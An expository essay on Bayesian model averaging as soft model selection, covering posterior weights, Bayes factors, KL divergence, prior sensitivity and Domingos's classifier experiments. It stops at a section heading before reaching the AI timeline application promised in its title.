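# Bayesian model averaging as soft model selection, and what it means for weights on AI timeline models

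## What a model weight is and how Bayes' rule sets it

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for making predictions from several models of the same process when nobody knows which one to trust. The prediction is a weighted average of the models' predictions, and each model's weight is its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data. Bayes' rule can put nearly all the weight on one model even when the forecaster believes none of them.

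*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) traces the idea to papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys wrote from 1919 onwards and to Jeffreys's book *Theory of Probability* (1939). Alan Turing reached similar ideas independently while working on the Enigma codes. The tutorial *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) gives the usual modern motive, which is that analysts who pick one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data ignore the uncertainty in that choice and become overconfident.

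### From prior weight to posterior weight

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every possible data set. For example, the data might record whether each of ten days was wet or dry. One simple model fixes the chance of rain at 50% every day, regardless of earlier weather, so any particular sequence of ten days has probability 1/1024. Most models also contain parameters, which are unknown numbers, and a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data. A second rain model might assume the same unknown chance of rain every day, with every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible at the start.

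Each model also needs a prior weight, written $p(M_k)$ for model $k$. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) defines it in the conventional way, as the probability, before seeing the data, that $M_k$ is the true model. When analysts have little prior information, they commonly give all the models equal prior weight. Jeffreys preferred to give simpler laws more weight.

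The data enter through the marginal likelihood, the probability a model gave to the observed data $D$, averaged over its parameters $\theta_k$ under their prior:

$$p(D \mid M_k) = \int p(D \mid \theta_k, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\, d\theta_k$$

The first factor inside the integral is the probability of the data at one setting of the parameters, and the second is the prior plausibility of that setting. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, describe the integral as the probability of seeing the observed data, calculated before any data arrived.

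Averaging penalizes a flexible model for including rates that fit the data poorly. Suppose eight of the ten days are wet. At the best-fitting rate, 80%, the observed sequence has a probability of about 1/149, but the open-rate model did not specify that rate in advance. Averaged over all the rates it allowed, the probability is 1/495, still about twice the fixed model's 1/1024. If five days had been wet, the average would have been 1/2772, and the fixed model's probability would have been 2.7 times as high.

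For the same reason, the marginal likelihood depends heavily on the width of the analyst's prior on the parameters. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate will probably fall between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a scale of 10 is already almost flat over that range, so widening the scale to 100 hardly changes the estimate, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly ten. Two analysts can therefore agree on the models, the data and even the fitted parameters, yet report very different weights.

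Bayes' rule combines the prior weight and the marginal likelihood into the posterior weight:

$$p(M_k \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(D \mid M_j)\, p(M_j)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of models on the list, and $j$ runs over all of them. The denominator includes only the listed models, so the weights sum to one however good or bad the list is.

Suppose models A and B each start with a weight of 50%, and A gave the observed data a probability of 0.3 while B gave them 0.1. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B, which sum to 0.20. A's new weight is therefore 0.15/0.20 = 75%, and B's is 25%. The data affect the weights only through the three-to-one ratio of the probabilities, so probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 would have led to the same weights.

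The averaged prediction for any quantity of interest $\Delta$ (tomorrow's rainfall, say) is then

$$p(\Delta \mid D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\Delta \mid M_k, D)\, p(M_k \mid D)$$

where $p(\Delta \mid M_k, D)$ is the prediction of model $k$ after its own parameters have been fitted to the data. If A now puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% and B puts it at 40%, the average is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%.

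The weights also affect how uncertain the averaged forecast is. Suppose A predicts 10 mm of rain and B predicts 20 mm, each with a standard deviation of 2 mm. At weights of 75% and 25%, the average has a mean of 12.5 mm and a standard deviation of about 4.8 mm, mostly because the models disagree. At 99% and 1%, the mean is 10.1 mm and the standard deviation falls to about 2.2 mm, although neither model's prediction has changed.

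Weights on real data can be less lopsided. Sroka and colleagues reproduce an analysis from the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, in which the candidate models used different sets of measurements to predict survival among about 300 patients in a trial of a liver-disease drug. The top model had a posterior weight of 17%, and the second had 7%.

A 75% weight on a model means different things depending on how it was set. Bayes' rule sets the weights in BMA, but a forecaster can also choose them by judgement or by how well the resulting average predicts.

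### Odds, Bayes factors and log odds

With two models it is easier to follow the ratio of their weights, the odds. Dividing one posterior weight by the other cancels the denominator and leaves

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid D)}{p(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)} \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}$$

The ratio of marginal likelihoods in the middle is the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds. In the hand-worked case it is 3, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into 3 to 1. On Kass and Raftery's rough verbal scale, a factor between 1 and 3 is hardly worth mentioning, 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong, and above 150 is very strong.

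Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of two models' weights. They are 0 when the weights are equal, positive when the first model's weight is larger, and negative when it is smaller. Each new batch of data adds the logarithm of its Bayes factor to the log odds. The table follows model A through successive batches that each favour it by three to one.

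| Batches | Odds for A | Log odds | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 3.3 | 96.4% |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 4.4 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 5.5 | 99.6% |

The log odds rise in equal steps, while the weight rises in smaller and smaller steps as it approaches 100%. Odds of 99 to 1 are log odds of 4.6, so five modest batches are enough to exceed them.

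Turing worked on this scale during the war. Good (1979), who had been Turing's statistical assistant, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Turing used logarithms to base 10 and called the unit a ban, after Banbury, where printers produced the sheets for recording the evidence. Good thought a tenth of a ban, or deciban, was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive intuitively. Odds of 99 to 1 are about 20 decibans.

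One condition applies to the adding. Each observation has to count at the probability a model gave it in the light of the earlier observations. The open-rate rain model shows why. Before any data it gives rain a probability of 1/2, the same as the fixed model, so a first wet day leaves the odds alone. After that day its probability of rain rises to 2/3, and a second wet day therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by 4/3. Written out for observations $y_1$ to $y_n$, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

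$$\log p(D \mid M_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, M_k)$$

Each term on the right is a log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what then happened. Kass and Raftery point out that the log Bayes factor is therefore the difference between two models' total log scores, which shows which model better predicted the data as they arrived. This interpretation does not require either model to be true.

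### Measuring how wrong a model is

If log scores measure success on the data so far, the natural measure of a model's error is the log score it can expect to lose. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the expected log-score loss per observation from predicting with a model instead of the true distribution. With $p$ for the true distribution, $q$ for the model's, and $y$ running over the possible outcomes,

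$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose each day has an independent 70% chance of rain. A model that always gives a 60% chance has a KL divergence of 0.7 × log(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. A model that always gives a 90% chance has a divergence of about 0.154, roughly seven times as much. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Good credits Turing with the corresponding remark that the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis cannot be negative, though the inequality itself was older.

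The divergence depends on which distribution is the truth and which is the model's, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. If the truth is 70% and the model's figure is 90%, the divergence is 0.154, but if the two are swapped, it is 0.116. A model that gives zero probability to something that can happen has an infinite divergence, however well it does otherwise.

A forecaster who does not know the true distribution cannot calculate any of these numbers directly, but can still compare models. According to lecture notes from Stanford University, a model's expected log score equals the true distribution's expected log score minus the model's KL divergence. The first term is the same for every model, so it cancels when two models are compared, and the difference between their average log scores estimates the difference between their divergences.

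A misspecified model is one that cannot reproduce the process that generated the data, whatever its parameters. For example, rainy days tend to cluster, and a model that treats days as independent cannot reproduce this clustering, whatever probability of rain it uses. More data will correct a badly estimated parameter, but in a misspecified model it only moves the estimate toward the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the true process.

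### Whether the true process is on the list

In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted modelling problems into three settings by how the list of models relates to the true process. Yao and colleagues restate these settings, in which M stands for the list.

- **M-closed:** the true process is on the list, though nobody knows which entry it is. Someone draws one of three dice with known biases from a bag and reports the rolls but not the die.
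- **M-complete:** the true process is off the list but can be specified. A meteorologist trusts a full physical simulation but forecasts with a few short equations because the simulation takes too long to run.
- **M-open:** the true process is off the list and cannot be specified. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, offer the works of Shakespeare as a sequence of letters, where one can try to predict the next letter but not write down the mechanism that produced it.

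Statisticians draw the boundary between M-complete and M-open problems in slightly different places, as *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes. Clarke and colleagues call a problem M-complete if a true model is imaginable but too complicated to write out, and M-open only if no true model is imaginable. Yao and colleagues would call the first kind M-open too. In both cases, the true process is missing from the list of models.

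Researchers also disagree about how common each setting is. According to *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018), real problems are almost always M-open. Clarke and colleagues think M-complete problems matter most to working scientists, since most investigators believe that a true model of their subject exists even if they can only approximate it. Neither side treats M-closed as the normal case. Yet conventional BMA assumes it, according to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), and the usual software starts from a neutral prior over the listed models, assuming that one of them is true. The survey *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) says the main objection to using BMA in M-open problems is the discomfort of assigning probabilities to the listed models while knowing that the true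 model is not among them.

### Three questions a set of weights might answer

Weights on a list of models might be used to identify the model that generated the data, the model closest to the process that did, or the blend of models that predicts best. In the M-closed setting, with plenty of data, these answers coincide, because the model that generated the data has a divergence of zero and no blend can beat it. Otherwise they can differ. In the earlier example, where the chance of rain is 70%, the list might contain only the 60% model and the 90% model. Neither generated the data, but the 60% model is closer to the process that did. The best blend puts two-thirds of the weight on the 60% model and one-third on the 90% model, which gives a forecast of exactly 70%.

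Formally, as Mattei explains, a model's posterior weight is the probability that the model generated the data, given those data, the chosen priors and the assumption that one of the listed models is true. For this reason, the computer scientist Thomas Minka has called BMA "soft model selection". Mattei prefers a looser reading, the probability that the model is the most useful on the list, which is more like asking which model is closest to the truth. Stacking, a separate technique, chooses the weights whose mixture best predicts held-out observations. Clyde and Iversen (2013), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, also choose weights for their predictive value, and treat the models as actions available to the forecaster instead of possible states of the world.

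## The case for weighting models by posterior probability

The case for BMA starts from the overconfidence that comes with picking one model and ignoring the rest. Mark Steel's survey *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* gives an example from research on capital punishment. Steven Durlauf and colleagues wrote down 20 models of the murder rate that differed in, for example, how they treated states with no recorded murders. The estimated net number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9, which an analyst who reported only one model would have hidden.

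Steel accepts that selecting a single model can be right when the goal is to find the true model and it is among the candidates. But most questions in economics are about something else, such as next year's inflation or the effect of schooling on growth, and Steel sees no reason to make those answers depend on one model.

### A worked example

The liver-disease trial in the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues shows how averaging differs from selecting a single model. According to Sroka and colleagues, 123 of the patients died during the study, and the analysis considered 15 candidate predictors of survival. A standard stepwise search, which drops predictors one at a time, chose the model with the highest posterior weight, but that weight was only 17%. The top ten models together had about 62%.

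The selected model overstated the evidence for some predictors. Its p-value for copper in the urine was 0.009, meaning a link that strong would rarely arise by chance if copper did not matter. Yet models without copper had 28% of the posterior weight.

The tutorial tested the predictions by splitting the patients at random into two halves with 61 deaths in each. It fitted the models and set the weights on one half, then scored the forecasts on the other. The score for each death was based on the probability the method had given that this patient, out of all those still at risk, would be the one to die. The total log loss (the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better) was 217.1 for BMA, 220.7 for the stepwise model and 221.6 for the model with the highest weight. BMA's total was 3.6 lower than the stepwise model's, which over 61 deaths means that its probabilities for the deaths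 were about 6% higher on average.

The tutorial also used each method to sort the test patients into risk groups. In BMA's high-risk group 81% died, against 75% for the stepwise model and 72% for the top-weighted model. In a comment published with the tutorial, the statistician David Draper gave standard errors of five or six percentage points for these figures and called the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". He thought that averaging over many random splits would probably make the difference statistically significant, but that it would still be small in practice.

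Draper expected larger gains from averaging where data are scarce relative to the number of candidate predictors. The tutorial's second example, which predicts body fat from 13 measurements on 251 people, supports this. Draper fitted one model with all 13 predictors, and its 90% prediction intervals contained only 86.4% of the held-out values. Models chosen by standard selection methods did worse, while BMA did at least as well as the full model. When Draper simulated a data set ten times as large with the same averages and correlations, the full model's intervals contained 89.2%, so the overconfidence had almost disappeared without averaging.

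### Why averaging is optimal when the prior is right

A theorem also supports BMA. *Model Uncertainty* (Clyde and George, 2004) describes the process it assumes. A lottery picks a model, with probabilities equal to the prior weights, and then picks that model's parameters from their prior. The model then generates the data. If the data really arise in this way, a model's posterior weight is the probability, given the data, that the lottery picked it.

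In the earlier forecast, model A has a weight of 75% and puts the chance of rain at 80%, while model B has a weight of 25% and puts it at 40%. If we run the lottery many times and keep only the runs that produce the observed data, A is the source in three-quarters of them and B in the rest. Rain therefore follows in 70% of these runs, which matches BMA's forecast. A forecaster who selects A and says 80% loses about 0.028 in expected log score, the KL divergence between the two forecasts. Since a divergence is never negative, no other forecast based on the same data can do better on average. Clyde and George give the matching result that the mean of the averaged forecast minimizes expected squared error.

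The result requires the true model to be on the list and the priors to match the lottery, both between models and within them. It is also an average over many runs of the lottery. In a run where A is the source, a forecaster who used A alone would do better than BMA. Steel acknowledges that BMA's performance depends on the process that generated the data, and mentions anecdotal evidence that ordinary least squares can have smaller squared errors when there are few candidate predictors.

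### A guarantee that needs no true model

Another argument for BMA drops the lottery altogether. Suppose a forecaster predicts each observation in turn and updates the weights after each one. Write $w_k$ for the prior weight of model $k$. By Bayes' rule, BMA's forecast for observation $i$ is

$$p_{\mathrm{BMA}}(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p(y_1, \ldots, y_i \mid M_k)}{\sum_k w_k\, p(y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1} \mid M_k)}$$

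Multiplying the forecasts for all the observations gives the probability BMA assigned to the whole data set. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

$$p_{\mathrm{BMA}}(D) = \sum_k w_k\, p(D \mid M_k)$$

None of the terms in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. For any listed model $j$, therefore, $p_{\mathrm{BMA}}(D) \ge w_j\, p(D \mid M_j)$. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs turns this into a statement about total log loss:

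$$-\ln p_{\mathrm{BMA}}(D) \;\le\; -\ln p(D \mid M_j) + \ln \frac{1}{w_j}$$

BMA's total log loss exceeds that of any listed model by at most the logarithm of one over that model's prior weight. With ten equally weighted models, the limit is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss using natural logarithms). This limit applies to the whole sequence, however long, so over 1,000 observations it averages 0.0023 nats each. Going from ten equally weighted models to a hundred raises the limit to only 4.6 nats.

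The derivation assumes nothing about where the data came from, so it holds even if every model is wrong. Bertrand Clarke, commenting on the paper by Yao and colleagues, describes this kind of forecasting as a game. Advisers announce their forecasts, nature then chooses any outcome, and the forecaster tries to limit the shortfall against whichever adviser turns out best. BMA keeps the shortfall within the limit, though it is not the exact solution to the game.

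BMA's total log score can never be higher than that of the best listed model in hindsight, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The advantage of BMA is that the forecaster doesn't have to know in advance which model will score best.

This ceiling means that BMA can fall far behind the best blend. In the earlier example with a 70% chance of rain, the best blend of the 60% and 90% models forecasts exactly 70% every day. Over 1,000 days, the 60% model's expected loss is about 22 nats more than the blend's. BMA, starting from equal weights, is guaranteed to finish at most 0.7 nats behind the 60% model, but it has almost no chance of finishing ahead of that model. Its expected loss is therefore also about 22 nats more than the blend's, and the gap grows with every day.

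The guarantee also applies only to log loss. Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide, in another comment on the same paper, describe a case where models with good log scores gave bad estimates. The task was to estimate a flat curve using polynomials of increasing complexity. About half the data points had no noise, which none of the models allowed for. With 50 data points and 30 models, BMA put nearly all its weight on the most complex polynomials and estimated the curve very poorly. Those models had good log scores because each averaged over many bad curves, and those averages happened to match the spread of the data.

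### When every model on the list is wrong

Steel quotes a stronger claim from Edward George, who co-wrote *Model Uncertainty*. George argues that BMA is well suited to improving on a single selected model even when every model on the list is wrong, because averaging expands the list to include "adaptive convex combinations of models". These are weighted averages whose weights are non-negative, sum to one and change with the data. Such an average can be closer to the truth than any of the models in it.

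The rain example shows when this works. The table assumes equal prior weights and exactly 70% wet days at each stage. The last column gives the averaged forecast's KL divergence, or expected loss on the next day. The 60% model alone has a KL divergence of 0.022.

| Days observed | Wet days | Weight on the 60% model | Averaged forecast | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 75.0% | 0.006 |
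| 10 | 7 | 79% | 66.3% | 0.003 |
| 20 | 14 | 93% | 62.0% | 0.014 |
| 40 | 28 | 99.5% | 60.2% | 0.021 |

After ten days the averaged forecast is much better than either model's. After 40 days it is almost identical to the 60% model's, so the benefit of averaging has nearly disappeared. The best weight on the 60% model is two-thirds throughout, but the weights from Bayes' rule only pass close to that value as they concentrate on a single model.

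George's argument therefore holds while several models still have substantial weight, as in the liver-disease data, and stops holding as one model gains nearly all the weight. It is also about predicting new data with the current weights, which the test on the second half of the patients measured. The ceiling on BMA's total log score, counted from the first observation, still applies.

Steel responds separately to the discomfort of putting probabilities on models that nobody believes, by treating the prior weights as beliefs about which models would be "useful proxies for" the true process. Steel therefore does not regard a list of wrong models as a serious additional problem for BMA. This reading gives an analyst a reason to assign the weights but does not change how Bayes' rule updates them, so the table would look the same.

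### The objection about priors inside each model

An analyst who accepts all these arguments still has to deal with the weights' sensitivity to the prior inside each model. Widening a vague prior tenfold can cut a model's weight roughly tenfold, as in the example from Yao and colleagues. To see why, suppose observations vary around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for that mean is a normal distribution centred on zero. If the first observation is 0.5, the model gives it a probability density of about 0.040 when the prior has a standard deviation of 10, and about 0.0040 when it is 100. After that observation, both versions expect the next value to be near 0.5 with almost the same spread, and their later forecasts are also nearly identical. The version with the wider prior therefore never makes up the factor of ten, or 2.3 nats, that it lost at the start.

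If the model would otherwise have tied with one rival at 50%, the wider prior leaves it with about 9%. The effect multiplies across parameters, so widening the priors on three parameters tenfold each can cut the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 1,000. Steel notes that this sensitivity does not shrink as the sample grows. A fixed shift of 2.3 in the log odds matters little when the data favor one model by hundreds of nats, but it can determine the weights when the models predict about equally well.

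Very vague priors take this to an extreme. Clyde and George describe the Lindley–Bartlett paradox, in which a wide enough prior on an effect makes the Bayes factor overwhelmingly favour the model with no effect, unless the estimated effect is extremely large. Fernández, Ley and Steel (1998), in *Benchmark Priors for Bayesian Model Averaging*, warn that diffuse priors can have unexpected consequences for model probabilities. Andrew Gelman, replying to a reader in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* (2011), objects that models' posterior probabilities depend crucially on aspects of the priors that nobody can test. The example above fits this objection because only the first observation distinguishes a scale of 10 from one of 100.

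One reply is that a very wide prior is an assumption about the world, and a model that uses one deserves its lower weight. The blog post *(This is not by Andrew)* (2017) explains that a prior and a model together generate predictions of new data. A prior with a scale of 100 implies that the first observation will probably be dozens of units from zero. An analyst who never believed that chose the wrong prior. Hoeting and colleagues recommend a prior wide enough to be fairly flat over the values the data support, but not much wider. This rules out the worst choices but leaves a range of reasonable ones.

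Statisticians have also proposed standard widths for priors. One is the unit information prior, which contains as much information as a single observation. Regressions often use the g-prior, in which one number, $g$, sets the width for all the coefficients. Setting $g$ to the number of observations, which is 251 for the body-fat data, gives the unit information prior. By the formula in Steel's survey, each additional predictor then divides a model's marginal likelihood by about 16 (the square root of 251), before accounting for any improvement in fit. The prior in the tutorial was closer to a $g$ of 2,000, which raises the divisor to about 45.

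Reasonable priors can produce different weights. In *Replicating the Body Fat Example from "Bayesian Model Averaging"*, BMS Add-ons repeated the tutorial's body-fat analysis using a g-prior about as wide as the tutorial's prior but with a different structure. The best model received a weight of 20%, compared with 14% in the tutorial. However, the estimated coefficients and the probability that each predictor belonged in the model changed little, and these are the quantities an analyst would probably report.

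Another option is to let the data help set the width, either by estimating it directly or by giving $g$ its own prior. Clyde and George favour such methods partly because simulations had shown that no fixed default performs well in every situation. Steel adds that forecasts of unseen data can test the prior as well as the model, though this test is weak in cases like Gelman's, where the prior hardly affects the forecasts.

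Hoeting and colleagues suggest reporting results from the unit information prior as a baseline, alongside results from other priors. Critics think this prior favours simple models too much, and Hoeting and colleagues accept that it is clearly too wide in some sociological examples. But they see its caution as an advantage, because an analyst can be more confident that an effect is real if the results support it even under this prior.

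## Domingos's experiments and Minka's reply

The liver-disease and body-fat analyses tested BMA on forecasts of survival and of measured quantities. Machine-learning researchers more often test classifiers, models that assign each case to a class (a flower to its species, for example), and count how often they are right. BMA did badly on several tests of this kind that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos ran in the late 1990s, losing to methods with much less theory behind them. Domingos concluded that BMA overfits, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in new data. Minka replied that BMA had worked as designed, but that the task called for a different method.

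### Posterior weights against equal votes

Bagging draws many random samples with replacement from the training data, each as large as the original data set, and trains one model on each. The models then classify every new case by an equal vote. On average, a sample contains about 63% of the original examples, some more than once, so the models differ.

In *Why Does Bagging Work?* (1997), Domingos tested two explanations of why this voting reduces error. One was that bagging approximates BMA. A sensible learning program turns each sample into a fairly probable model, and the vote averages over those models. If this is why bagging works, weighting each model's vote by its posterior probability should reduce error further.

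Domingos tried this on 26 public databases, with subjects ranging from heart disease to credit. For each database, he used the program C4.5 to learn 25 decision trees from 25 random samples. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends by assigning an example to a class. All the trees had equal prior weights, so their posterior weights depended only on how well each one fitted the training data. To measure error, Domingos trained on nine-tenths of the data and tested on the other tenth, repeating this ten times so that every example was used once for testing.

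Posterior weights did worse than equal votes on a large majority of the databases (for example, 19 out of 26) and on average. Domingos tried two ways of calculating the likelihood and two ways of using the trees' outputs, as votes or as probabilities, and the result held in every case. Further runs with 10, 50 and 100 models gave similar results.

A defender of the BMA explanation could answer that equal votes are posterior weights under an unusual prior, one that favours models with more training errors by just enough to cancel the likelihood. That prior could be sensible if the models with the fewest training errors had overfitted so badly that they did worst on new data. Domingos checked this by comparing each model's error on its own training sample with its error on the examples left out of that sample. The correlation was positive in 22 of the 26 databases, and above 0.5 in half of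 those. Models with fewer training errors therefore usually made fewer errors on unseen examples too, so a prior that penalized them should have made the predictions worse.

### Whether bagging changes the model space

The other explanation was that bagging changes the learner's model space, the set of models it can produce, or at least which models in that set it favors. C4.5 is biased toward simple models. A vote among 25 of them can have a much more complicated boundary between the classes than C4.5 would normally produce, which would help if this bias is too strong for the data.

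To separate this effect from averaging, Domingos built a single model that imitated the vote. He generated many random artificial examples, labelled each with the class the bagged models had voted for, and ran C4.5 on them. The output was one set of if–then rules, with no averaging.

Bagging had beaten the ordinary rule set on 22 of the databases. The imitation also beat the ordinary rule set on 18 of those 22, and its error reductions averaged 60% of bagging's. The imitation was more complex than the ordinary rule set on every database, typically by a factor of two to six. When Domingos varied the procedure's settings, error tended to fall as complexity rose.

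A single model thus kept more than half of bagging's gain, which is hard to explain if the gain comes from averaging over uncertainty about which model is right. Domingos concluded that bagging probably does not work by approximating BMA, and plausibly works at least partly by correcting an excessive preference for simplicity. Large enough trees can represent the same classifications as a vote among trees, which matters for the later dispute. In this experiment, bagging therefore mainly changed which classifications the learner arrived at, and did not need to add any that a single tree could not express.

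### The charge of overfitting

Earlier the same year, Domingos had tried BMA on four tasks in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction* (1997). In two of them, BMA combined several rule sets or several rules and was less accurate than simpler methods. In the other two, finding rules for trading foreign currency and learning concepts defined by a list of conditions, BMA usually gave the same result as the single best-fitting rule, even though the data were very noisy and the samples were small to medium-sized. In all four tasks, the weights were highly uneven even when the models' accuracies differed little, and often only one model affected the outcome.

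The currency and concept tasks help answer an objection to the bagging experiment. In principle, BMA averages over every model in the space, and 25 trees from random samples only roughly approximate that. In these two tasks, Domingos averaged over every possible rule, and one rule still dominated.

In *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, Domingos (2000) went back to combining rule sets and compared BMA with bagging and partitioning. Partitioning divides the training data into parts and learns a model from each. BMA had consistently higher error rates than both. Domingos attributed this to BMA's marked tendency to overfit, which contradicted an earlier belief that BMA solves or avoids overfitting.

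*Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) gives the accuracies from this study for bagging, BMA and a single model on 26 databases. The table shows the average accuracies and the results for four databases, including the one where BMA had its largest lead over bagging.

| Database | Single model | Bagging | BMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 26 | 76.89% | 78.68% | 76.55% |
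| Sonar | 75.4% | 80.3% | 72.7% |
| Breast cancer | 68.8% | 70.3% | 62.9% |
| Liver disorders | 66.6% | 74.2% | 67.0% |
| Lung cancer | 55.0% | 45.0% | 55.8% |

BMA was less accurate than bagging on 19 databases, more accurate on five and equally accurate on two. Its average accuracy was also slightly below that of a single model.

### How one more correct answer multiplies a weight by 17

The uneven weights follow from the usual way of giving a classifier a likelihood. A classifier that only names a class assigns no probability to the data, so the analyst has to add an assumption about errors. The common one is that the classifier is the true rule, but each example's recorded class has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The classifier then gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to each example it classifies correctly and $\varepsilon$ to each of the others. If it gets $r$ out of $n$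 examples right, the probability of all the recorded classes is

$$p(D \mid h) = (1-\varepsilon)^{r}\, \varepsilon^{\,n-r}$$

where $h$ is the classifier. Monteith and colleagues work this out for two classifiers on 100 examples, using each one's own error rate as $\varepsilon$. The classifier with 95% accuracy gives the data a probability of $0.95^{95} \times 0.05^{5}$, or about $2.39 \times 10^{-9}$. The classifier with 94% accuracy gives $0.94^{94} \times 0.06^{6}$, or about $1.39 \times 10^{-10}$. The ratio is 17, so with equal prior weights the better classifier gets about 94.5% of the weight, on the strength of one example in a hundred. With the same two accuracies on 1,000 examples, the ratio would be about two trillion.

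The size of the factor depends mostly on $\varepsilon$, and a small lead shifts the odds more when the classifiers are more accurate. If both classifiers used an error rate of 5%, one more correct answer would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.05, which is 19. With an error rate of 20%, it would multiply them by only 4.

A factor of 17 is right if one of the two classifiers is the rule behind the data and the recorded classes contain errors at about the assumed rate. If neither is the true rule, a one-point lead is weak evidence about which will do better on new cases. At 95% accuracy on 100 examples, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the lead could easily disappear in a new sample. The lead is even weaker evidence if the classifiers were trained on the same examples used to weight them. According to Monteith and colleagues, Domingos complained that BMA puts too much weight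 on the classifier with the highest likelihood.

### When averaging beats bagging

Davidson and Fan (2006), in *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging*, judged averaging more favourably. They expected it to do best when the data leave a lot of doubt about which model is best, for example because many examples are mislabelled or because there are many classes and few examples of each. In a longer draft of the paper, they acknowledge that their results may seem to contradict Domingos's, and explain that they deliberately chose conditions with great uncertainty about the model.

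They tested two averaging methods. The first uses random decision trees, whose questions are chosen at random, and needs the training data only to estimate the class probabilities at the end of each branch. The second, parametric bootstrap averaging, fits a simple probability model to the data, simulates new training sets from it and trains a tree on each. Both methods average the trees' probabilities. In the three tests in the table below, both used 30 trees, while bagging and boosting, the methods they were compared with, used 100. Boosting trains models in sequence, giving more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong.

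The table gives error rates averaged over the data sets in each test. In the biased-sample test, Davidson and Fan sorted the training examples by their attributes and removed the first tenth. In the newsgroup test, the classifiers were trained on the earlier 60% of posts to online discussion groups and then predicted which of two groups each later post came from.

| Test | Random trees | Parametric bootstrap | Bagging | Boosting |
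|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of training classes wrong (5 data sets) | 18.2% | 18.6% | 22.1% | 29.9% |
| Biased training sample (5 data sets) | 11.6% | 11.8% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Later newsgroup posts (6 pairs of groups) | 9.6% | 9.3% | 14.4% | 10.9% |

On four further data sets with 6 to 19 classes, all four methods used the same number of trees in each run (100, 250 or 500). Parametric bootstrap averaging beat both competitors on all four data sets, and random trees beat them on three.

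These large differences do not support posterior weights of the kind Domingos tested. Davidson and Fan present both methods as approximations to BMA, but neither multiplies a tree's weight by its likelihood. Every tree they generate counts equally, so a tree with 95% training accuracy has no advantage over one with 94%. They also changed the standard software so that bagging counted votes instead of averaging probabilities, which may account for some of the gap. The experiments show that an equally weighted average of varied trees can beat bagging when the training data are poor, but not whether the highly unequal weights from Bayes' rule would have done the same. Davidson and Fan say that with very plentiful data BMA would put most of its weight on one tree and do no better than that tree alone.

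A theoretical result bears more directly on the overfitting charge. In *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers*, Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004) studied a weighted vote in which each classifier's weight is $e^{-\eta \hat{\varepsilon}}$, where $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is its error rate on the training data and $\eta$ is a number the analyst chooses. The method abstains when the two possible classes have nearly equal total weight. Freund and colleagues proved that when the method does not abstain, a different training sample would rarely change its predictions. They also proved that with a suitable $\eta$, the vote without abstentions has at most about twice the error of the best classifier on the list. The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed process, but not that any listed classifier is the true rule.

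Exponential weights are therefore compatible with protection against overfitting, as long as they don't rise too steeply with accuracy. BMA's weights under the error assumption above have this exponential form, with $\eta = n \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is about 294 for 100 examples and an error rate of 5%. The conditions in Freund and colleagues' theorems limit $\eta$ to at most 20 for 100 examples. A lead of one percentage point in accuracy multiplies a classifier's weight by about 1.2 when $\eta$ is 20, and by 19 when it is 294, as in BMA.

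### Minka's three circles

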